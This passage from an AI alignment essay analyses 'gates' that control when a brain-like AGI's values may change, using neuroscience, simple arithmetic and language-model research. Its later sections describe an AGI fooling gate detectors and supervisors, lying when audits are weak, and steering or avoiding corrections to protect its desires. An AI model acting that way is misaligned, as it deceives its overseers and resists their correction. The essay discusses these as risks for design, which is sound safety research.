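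Holding value changes for a supervisor's approval would exaggerate whatever the AGI learned if it kept calculating errors from the old values. Suppose a kind of act starts with a value of 0 and earns a reward of 1 each time, and the learning rate is 0.1. Normally the error shrinks as the value rises, so after twenty acts the value is 0.88. If the error is always calculated from the old value, it stays at 1, so the twenty held changes add up to 2. A supervisor who approved them all would give the act twice its correct value. To avoid this, the learning algorithm has to include the held changes when it predicts reward, while the part that chooses actions ignores them until the supervisor approves them.

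It is also unclear what a supervisor would inspect. A person could not interpret a held change of 0.022 to one of a billion unlabelled weights. A better test would run two copies of the AGI, one with the held changes and one without, and compare their decisions. This roughly doubles the computing needed for each test, and reveals only differences in situations that somebody thought to try. The copies would also need to be unable to tell that they were being tested.

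Reviewing changes in batches saves time, but the supervisor has to accept or reject each batch as a whole. If the changes held for review over a day make the AGI both more patient and more secretive, the supervisor can't accept the patience without the secrecy. Smaller batches separate good changes from bad ones better but take longer to review.

### What should open the gate?

A fixed schedule is the simplest control signal. The gate might open only from nine to ten each morning, when trusted supervisors teach the AGI, so nothing a stranger does in the afternoon can open it. But the AGI's model of the world will include the lessons. Whenever it is honest during a lesson, the concepts "being honest" and "being honest in a lesson" are both active and leave equal traces, so both gain value at the same rate. Experience outside lessons can't separate them, because the gate is shut. Opening the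 gate at irregular times, in situations that resemble ordinary work, would make "being honest in a lesson" less useful as a predictor of reward, but it would also expose the AGI to more of the experiences that the schedule was meant to exclude.

A hardwired detector is closer to Byrnes's theory of the brain. The gate on social values would open when detectors for faces, speech and so on indicated that a person was present. Byrnes expects existing machine-learning methods could supply these detectors, and says good ones for speech surely exist already. He would tune them to people rather than animals, whereas the detectors in human brains also respond to charismatic animals.

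It is hard to make the detector accurate enough, because an AGI may spend little of its time with people. Suppose people are present 1% of the time, and the detector fires in 95% of those moments and in 5% of all others. In every 10,000 moments, it fires 95 times correctly and 495 times by mistake, so about five-sixths of the updates the gate allows happen when no person is present. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would cut the mistakes to about 10. Even then, a recording might open the gate, unless the detector required a live response at the right moment, as the songbirds' dopamine system seemed to.

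In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI's social drives might fail to respond to people, or respond so strongly to teddy bears that the AGI spends resources on their welfare. He also thinks that people constantly and unconsciously decide whether to empathise with somebody or shut them out, depending partly on which feels better. An AGI that could direct its own attention might similarly keep a detector from firing by not looking at the people it was harming.

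It is also unclear how often such a gate would need to open. Byrnes argues both sides of a related question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that kindness needs regular contact with people who might notice bad behaviour, and that people start to behave badly without it. The optimist replies that this may depend on some setting in the brain that designers could change. If the pessimist is right, an AGI that worked alone for months would need occasional social lessons to keep its values.

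The gate could open in proportion to a learned estimate of how unsure the AGI is about a value, as in Lee and colleagues' agent. This would use experience efficiently, since settled values would barely move and new ones would adjust quickly. But confidence is a poor sign that a value is right. An unsure AGI with a learning rate of 0.1 would halve an error in seven corrections, while a confidently wrong one whose rate had fallen to 0.01 would need 69.

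Byrnes uses phobias as an example of how a belief can prevent its own correction. In someone with a phobia, the mere idea of a spider produces alarm, which then appears to confirm the brain's prediction of alarm. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not change that prediction, though carefully planned exposure therapy can. An AGI with an uncertainty gate might similarly need supervisors who could force the gate open.

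Designers might instead want the gate to close when the AGI is uncertain, so that it doesn't form values in situations it doesn't understand. This would guard against contrived surprises, but it would also stop the AGI from learning values in the unfamiliar situations for which it has none. In either design, the uncertainty estimator would have to be protected from learning, or experience could retrain the gate.

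Of the four signals, only human approval can depend on what a lesson means, but it is also the easiest to corrupt. It arrives late, and people can review only a small fraction of an AGI's experiences. They also tend to approve of good news, which biases the learned values upward even if every prediction error is correct.

The supervisor could reduce that bias by deciding whether a situation is suitable for learning before anyone knows how it turns out. For instance, she might approve a conversation between the AGI and a customer as a lesson without seeing the customer's rating. If her choice is unrelated to the rating, pleasant and unpleasant surprises pass the gate equally often. However, she can't block a lesson because of its outcome, so this procedure suits routine experience better than suspected tampering.

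Another problem is that the AGI might learn to value approval itself rather than the behaviour being approved. Byrnes notes that designers could choose whose approval an AGI cares about by using ordinary video classifiers to recognise those people. They would have less control over how it won that approval. If a supervisor called Hugh approves of a hundred actions, perhaps sixty involve honesty, but all of them involve Hugh approving. Byrnes makes this point about approval as a reward, but it also applies to a gate if Hugh's reaction occurs early enough to leave a trace, because "Hugh approves" would then be active in every lesson that got through. Hiding Hugh's decision from the AGI would avoid this, provided the AGI could not guess it.

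Requiring two signals to open the gate would make wrong openings rarer. If a detector opens wrongly 5% of the time, a supervisor opens wrongly 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a gate that requires both opens wrongly 0.5% of the time. If the detector recognises 95% of good lessons and the supervisor recognises 90%, the gate still admits about 86% of them. The biology is a reason to avoid the opposite arrangement, in which any one signal is enough, since Choi and colleagues had to inactivate three receptors to stop LTD. The calculation fails if a single deception can fool both signals, for example if the AGI stages a scene that convinces both the detector and the supervisor.

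### One gate or several?

With a single global gate, there is one signal to guard and one record to check, but opening the gate lets everything change at once. A lesson meant to make the AGI more patient with children could also change how much it values praise, money or winning arguments. Keeping the gate shut most of the time limits these side effects, but it also stops harmless habits from forming.

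Separate gates could protect different values in different situations. In Byrnes's theory, for example, the woman with the stressful boss has two predictors of the same bodily reaction. One learns only while she attends to her own body, and it responds when Zoe seems stressed. The other takes sights as its input and learns only while she attends to what she sees. It responds when Zoe might be coming to talk to her, because those conversations are stressful. The two predictors learn different things because they have different inputs and their gates open at different times. The compartments of the fly's mushroom body are better-tested evidence that a brain can divide learning this way.

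An AGI's designers might split the value function into channels, such as social conduct, practical habits and curiosity, and add up the channels' scores for each plan. They would then have to decide which error each channel learns from. If all the channels learn from one shared error, closing the gate on one channel can cause the others to learn what it would have learned.

Suppose flattery earns a reward of 1, and a social channel and a habit channel both start by valuing it at 0. If both gates are open and the traces are equal, each channel's value rises to 0.5, and learning stops because their total now predicts the reward. If the designers shut the social gate, the social channel stays at 0, and the remaining error drives the habit channel up to 1. The AGI ends up valuing flattery as much as it would have with both gates open, and an overseer who inspected only the social channel would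 find nothing wrong.

To prevent this, each channel needs its own reward and its own error. The social channel might learn only from rewards for social conduct, and the habit channel only from progress on tasks. Then, when the social gate is shut, the social error can't update any other channel. But someone has to assign each reward to a channel, and some rewards fit more than one. A customer's thanks could be a reward for finishing a task, for being kind or for flattering her. A ceiling like the one Byrnes proposes would be a useful second defence, because it limits how much a habit channel can contribute even if it receives the wrong rewards.

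### Matching the signal to the place

The timing of a control signal largely determines where it can act. A detector of people responds during an experience, so it can control trace formation. An uncertainty estimate can be read when the error arrives, which suits conversion. A careful human judgement may take days, so it suits consolidation. A schedule is known in advance and could control any of the three stages.

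The following pseudocode combines all three gates. Every weight in the value function has its own trace, held change and lasting value.

```
at every time step:
    F = formation gate, from 0 to 1
    C = conversion gate, from 0 to 1
    trace = trace × exp(−step length / τ) + F × activity
    error = reward + next value − present value
            (both values use lasting weight + held change)
    held change = held change + η × C × error × trace
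    choose an action using lasting weights only

at every review:
    if the reviewer approves:
        lasting weight = lasting weight + held change,
                         kept within fixed limits
    held change = 0
```

To use separate gates, the designers would run this procedure once for each channel, with a separate F, C and reward. If they set F and C permanently to 1, human review is the only gate. Approving every review automatically leaves only the first two gates and the fixed limits. In the visitor example, F is 0 at the moment of flattery, so the held change stays at 0. If the detector misses the visitor and F is 1, the held change is 0.022, and the reviewer can still reject it.

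The reviewer has a real chance only if she can recognise the lesson as bad. In a batch with thousands of detectors' mistakes, an entry of 0.022 for flattering one visitor would be easy to miss. The earlier gates are therefore useful even if unreliable, because they reduce how much a person has to review.

An engineer could also build simpler designs around one signal each:

| Design | Needs | Permits | Costs |
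|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, with one gate on trace formation | A clock that the AGI cannot alter | All value updates from experiences in lessons | Ignores what each lesson teaches, and wastes useful experience at other times |
| Detector of people, with a gate on trace formation in the social channel | Very few false alarms, and a separate social reward | Social learning in company, and other learning at any time | Imitations can open the gate, and the AGI may learn to look away |
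| Uncertainty estimate, with a conversion gate for each channel | An estimator that experience cannot retrain | Fast changes to unsettled values | Confident mistakes persist, and contrived surprises can open the gate |
| Human approval of held changes | Reviewers, extra memory and tests on copies | Changes that pass review | Slow learning, and blindness to whatever the tests omit |
| Inserted value with a ceiling on the others, as Byrnes proposes | A reliable way to find the right concept | Any update below the ceiling | Habits can outweigh the inserted value in plans that barely involve it |

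The schedule would be the easiest of these to try, and human approval of held changes would probably be the most informative, because the rejected changes would record what the AGI had been about to learn. Neither test requires an AGI. An experimenter could repeat the visitor example thousands of times in a small simulated agent with a known τ, varying when the gate closes and when the reward arrives. Whenever a gate on trace formation was shut during the flattery, the value of flattery should not change. If it did, the update would have come through a route that these equations leave out.

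## How can values change, or go wrong, behind a closed gate?

A closed gate keeps the weights of the value function from changing, but what an AGI wants and does also depends on the concepts those weights act on, its habits and beliefs, and whatever controls the gate. Some of the resulting failures have occurred in laboratories, others follow from the equations, and a few are guesses about machines that nobody has built.

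### The same weights, different concepts

Suppose an AGI represents each concept by a code of two numbers. To score a concept, it multiplies each number by a value weight and adds the results. Honesty has the code (1, 0) and flattery has the code (0, 1). With value weights of (1, 0), honesty scores 1 and flattery scores 0. The designers approve of these scores and close the gate.

The AGI keeps learning about the world, and this happens to change the codes. Honesty becomes (0.6, 0.8) and flattery becomes (0.8, −0.6). The two codes are as different as before, so the AGI can still tell the concepts apart. But the old weights now give honesty a score of 0.6 and flattery 0.8, so the AGI now prefers flattery even though there was no value update.

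A baby goose follows whatever conspicuous object it sees about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, normally its mother. Byrnes suggested that a learned detector for the mother updates only during those hours and then has a learning rate of zero for good. A reader of his online series pointed out that the rest of the brain keeps learning, so a frozen detector would slowly become less accurate.

Byrnes thought this was possible but not certain. He considered a detector that trains itself by updating as if it were sure whenever it is 95% confident of seeing the mother. This self-training might keep the detector on target, or it might gradually make the detector respond to patterns in noise, because nothing independent would correct it. He called all of this casual speculation.

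Recoding happens in real brains. Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that had learned a virtual maze. Of the neurons that responded strongly to a particular place, 60% changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, while the mice's behaviour stayed much the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used the same recordings to test how drift affects a fixed readout. They estimated each mouse's position, speed and heading from a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, the same method the AGI above uses to score concepts. Weights fitted to one day's recordings worked less well on other days, and the error grew as the days got further apart.

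However, much of the drift was harmless. One fixed set of weights, fitted to recordings from several days at once, worked fairly well on all of those days, and better than it would have if the drift had been random. But finding those weights required recordings from all of the days, whereas an AGI's designers would have to choose the value weights before they knew how its concepts would change.

Small weight changes of about 12–25% between sessions were enough to match the accuracy of weights fitted to each day. Rule and colleagues showed that a simple learning rule could make these changes using its own prediction errors. A closed gate would stop those errors from changing the weights.

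Byrnes has argued that the brain's links to meanings must be fairly stable after early childhood, because adults can understand memories that are decades old. This is compatible with drift if the brain keeps adjusting its readouts, but then the stability depends on continued learning, which the gate prevents.

Fixed readouts also fail in artificial networks. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes (simple readouts of a network's internal activity) to small language models, then kept training the models. Within 1,500 steps the probes performed little better than chance, although the information they had been reading was still there. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text during fine-tuning, although the model's activity still distinguished harmful from harmless text. A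 value function that takes a weighted sum of concepts would be vulnerable in the same way, although none of these readouts was a value function.

### Freeze the concepts, or refit the values?

The most direct solution is to freeze the concepts too. One commenter on Byrnes's post about sculpting desires couldn't think of another general solution for truly unfamiliar situations. But an AGI that could not revise its concepts would be much less useful. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a theory by Devalle and colleagues in which storing new memories may unavoidably cause drift, because the new memories overwrite synapses that old ones use.

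Freezing the synapses in a brain might not be enough, since *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that neural codes can drift while the synapses stay the same. An engineer has more control over an AGI, and could give the value function its own frozen copy of the old concepts while the rest of the system learned new ones. The value function would then have to evaluate every new invention in old terms, like someone from 1900 judging a policy on data privacy. No one has tried this on a brain-like AGI.

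The other option is to let the concepts change and keep refitting the value weights. The designers would save a set of examples with the scores they had when the gate closed, then adjust the weights to restore those scores whenever they changed. In the example above, new weights of (0.6, 0.8) bring honesty back to 1 and flattery back to 0. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* describes a simulated output neuron that tracks a drifting memory by adjusting its weights with a Hebbian rule, though less well when the drift is faster.

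Dingeto repaired the failed probes in a similar way, by comparing a model's activity on the same inputs before and after the extra training and calculating a correction. This needed no labelled inputs and restored the probes in all nine cases. Correcting for rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the codes had changed in other ways too.

Refitting needs many examples. If the designers had saved only the honesty example, weights of (1, 0.5) would also give honesty a score of 1, but would give flattery 0.5. A network with thousands of numbers in each code allows far more such errors. A correction that works for one group of concepts may also fail for another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that fine-tuning rearranged a model's representations of things outside the training data relative to one another, instead of shifting them all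 together.

A middle way is to let the network learn but discourage its codes from moving. The same paper reports less drift with self-distillation, in which a model trains partly to reproduce its own earlier outputs. Dingeto trained a language model of 160 million parameters together with extra readouts that rewarded it for keeping 64 chosen words readable. A fresh probe then identified which word was present with 99% accuracy. When training continued without the readouts, accuracy fell to 32% at 250 steps and 17% at 2,000. Using them at every tenth step kept it at 89%. These were single runs, and words outside the chosen set gained no protection.

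Even a perfect refit would restore only the old scores in old cases. If the meaning of a concept has changed, there may be no correct score to restore. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a readout that tracked a drifting population without information about what the neurons were responding to. It relied on which neurons fired together, and worked best when a few neurons changed suddenly rather than all of them gradually. But because such a readout uses only neural activity, it can respond to a change in the world as if the neural code had changed.

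An AGI would face the same ambiguity. Suppose its concept of a satisfied customer gradually becomes linked to customers who have stopped complaining rather than to those whose problems it has solved. The AGI might have recoded the concept, learned something true about customers, or begun to misunderstand satisfaction. Refitting is right in the first case, but it doesn't determine what the AGI should value in the other two. That question is closer to Byrnes's worry about concept extrapolation, which the drift experiments do not test.

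### New behaviour from old values

Learning a fact can also change an AGI's behavior. Suppose it values an honest report at 0.5, a successful lie at 1 and a detected lie at −5. If it thinks auditors catch 20% of lies, lying has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2, so it tells the truth. If it then learns that auditors catch only 2%, the expected value of lying rises to 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5, or 0.88, so it lies. The gate has still worked as intended, because it was supposed to let facts through.

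Better planning can also change an AGI's choices while its values stay fixed. A chess program with a fixed way of scoring positions chooses different moves when it searches further ahead. An AGI might likewise reject a plan that loses 1 point now, then adopt it after working out that it gains 3 points later.

Habits can also change if the gate covers only the value function. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a way to train language models that uses this separation between the value function and behaviour. A value model first learns from existing data, then guides the training of the language model's behaviour.

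The best reply is that most of this is desirable. An AGI that could not act on new facts would be useless, and the liar's fault is that it never valued honesty enough for its own sake. Designers could also limit habits. But a gate that protects values doesn't make behaviour predictable. Observers also can't be sure from unchanged behaviour that values have stayed the same. Byrnes, for example, wants to visit Paris but never has. Someone who watched only his travels would not know about the wish, or notice if it went away.

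### Stale values mislead their neighbours

Because a temporal-difference error depends partly on the value of the next state, a frozen value can mislead weights whose own gates are open.

Suppose a woman's trip to the bakery has three states: walking up the street, queuing and standing at the counter, where she gets a loaf. The loaves are poor, so each state has a value of 0.2. A gate then closes on the value of queuing. A new baker arrives, and the loaves are now worth 1. The errors on each visit are:

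street error = value of queue − value of street

queue error = value of counter − value of queue

counter error = 1 − value of counter

After many visits, the values settle as follows:

| State | Gate | Correct value | Learned value | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Open | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Queue | Shut | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Counter | Open | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The street's value is far too low, even though its gate is open and its error is zero. If a trip to the supermarket is worth 0.5, the woman will usually go there instead. Anyone who took zero error to mean that learning had succeeded would miss the problem.

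Because the value of queuing is frozen, the error in the queue never shrinks. If that error also trains her habits at a learning rate of 0.1, the habit of doing whatever she does in the queue, such as checking her phone, grows by 0.08 on every visit, or 8 over a hundred visits. If the value of queuing were also updated at that rate, the error would shrink and the habit would grow by only about 0.8 in total. A frozen value can therefore bring back the kind of drift that occurs when the third factor does not average zero.

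A milder version of this occurs when engineers train large language models. To save time, some systems learn from answers written by a slightly older version of the model, so the value function learns how well the older version performs. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *BRACE* that this biases the signal that trains the model's behaviour. If the older version would succeed 30% of the time from some point in an answer and the current one 50%, the current version's choices will look 0.2 better than expected on average, whether or not a particular choice helped. The gap they measured was largest near the start of an answer, where the two versions have the most text left to write and so the most room to differ. Their value function was out of date but not frozen, so it could eventually catch up.

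Longer eligibility traces can correct the value of the street. Let λ (lambda) be the fraction of a trace that survives from one state to the next. So far λ has been 0. If λ is 1, all three errors reach the trace left by the street, and they add up to:

(queue − street) + (counter − queue) + (1 − counter) = 1 − street

The frozen value of the queue cancels out, and the street learns its correct value of 1. If λ is 0.5, the street's value settles at 0.6. *VAPO* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, sets λ to 1 for its value function because this makes the updates unbiased. Zhao and colleagues correct for the model's changes over a limited stretch of text and rely on the actual final reward beyond it. On a long search task, their method scored 9.8% higher, in relative terms, than the best rival method.

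This remedy can defeat the purpose of a safety gate, though. Suppose that instead of queuing for a loaf, the AGI flatters a supervisor for praise worth 1, and the designers have frozen the value of flattery at 0. If λ is 0, the step before the flattery, such as asking for a private meeting, also stays at 0. If λ is 1, that step acquires a value of 1, and the AGI seeks meetings in which to flatter people. Even with λ at 0, the state just after the flattery reaches 1, and an agent that plans far enough ahead can find it. The designers could shut the gate on the whole sequence, but then the AGI couldn't learn anything else from it.

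### Mistakes and tricks at the gate

Baby geese also show that a detector can make mistakes. Without their mother, they may imprint on a boot or a box. If Byrnes is right about how imprinting works, the gate then closes and preserves the mistake.

A gate can also let in a wrong lesson along with the right one. Byrnes's theory relies on attention to keep irrelevant thoughts out of a lesson about spiders. A critic objected that someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike does not become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes conceded that the person would be paying attention to the bike too and might develop a weak fear of it, but he expected later encounters with harmless bikes to erase that fear. Those encounters can erase it only if the gate also opens for harmless bikes; if it opened only for spiders, the fear could last indefinitely.

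An agent that can predict when the gate will open might also choose which experiences change its values. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and an AGI might avoid corrections for a similar reason. Suppose a type of act is worth +1 in half of all situations and −1 in the other half, so its average value is 0. If the AGI avoids the situations where the act is worth −1 whenever the gate is open, it will learn a value of +1. It might instead seek situations that open the gate when it expects an update it likes.

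Byrnes thinks an AGI would by default try to protect its desires, because a changed desire could ruin its plans. For the same reason, someone working hard to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made her content with the world as it is. He adds that this isn't inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want. One reader doubted that a superhuman AGI would welcome such changes, arguing that people do so only because they don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

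The best defence against this kind of selection is for the designers to choose the AGI's situations and open the gate at random in some of them, so that the AGI can neither predict nor arrange when it opens. But a random gate lets in bad lessons as readily as good ones, so the designers would still have to make sure the AGI learned the right things from those situations.

Addiction is the closest biological case of something taking control of the third factor. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. Cocaine slows its removal, and nicotine makes dopamine neurons more active. In 2004 the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed a model in which a drug, unlike an ordinary reward, keeps producing a positive error however well the user predicts it. If that error is always at least 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose raises the drug's value by at least 0.05, so a hundred doses add at least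 5. By contrast, the value of an ordinary reward worth 1 would stop rising at 1.

This can't be the whole explanation. If the error never disappeared, a new cue that accompanied an expected dose would always gain value. In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in rats and found that an earlier cue could still block learning about a new one. Withdrawal, stress and circumstances also matter, and most people who drink alcohol never become addicted to it.

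Addiction is also an imperfect model of a captured gate, because dopamine can act as an error signal as well as a gate. In Redish's model, the drug falsifies the error signal, and a separate gate that closed while the drug was acting would prevent learning from it. The danger is that an AGI already drawn to a false reward would have a reason to keep that gate open.

Finally, if an AGI's values were wrong when the gate closed, no later lesson can put them right until somebody opens it.

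### Which failures have the best evidence?

This ranking is based on the strength of the evidence, not on potential harm. The two conjectured failures at the bottom might be the most dangerous, because both would be hard for a supervisor to notice.

| Failure | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recoded concepts make fixed weights inaccurate | Demonstrated | Readouts of mouse cortex and language models, though not yet a value function |
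| Behaviour changes while values stay fixed | Demonstrated for trained behaviour, derived for beliefs and planning | Language models trained against a value model that had learned beforehand, and simple calculations |
| Stale values distort other learning | Derived for frozen values, demonstrated for outdated ones | The equations of temporal-difference learning, and the training of language models |
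| A detector opens the gate for the wrong thing | Derived, with a suggestive case in animals | Geese that imprint on boots, if a gate on learning explains imprinting |
| A closed gate blocks wanted corrections | Derived | The definition of a gate |
| A valued concept changes its meaning | Conjectured | Byrnes's argument about unfamiliar situations |
| An AGI manipulates its own gate | Conjectured | Analogies with people who avoid or seek changes in their desires |
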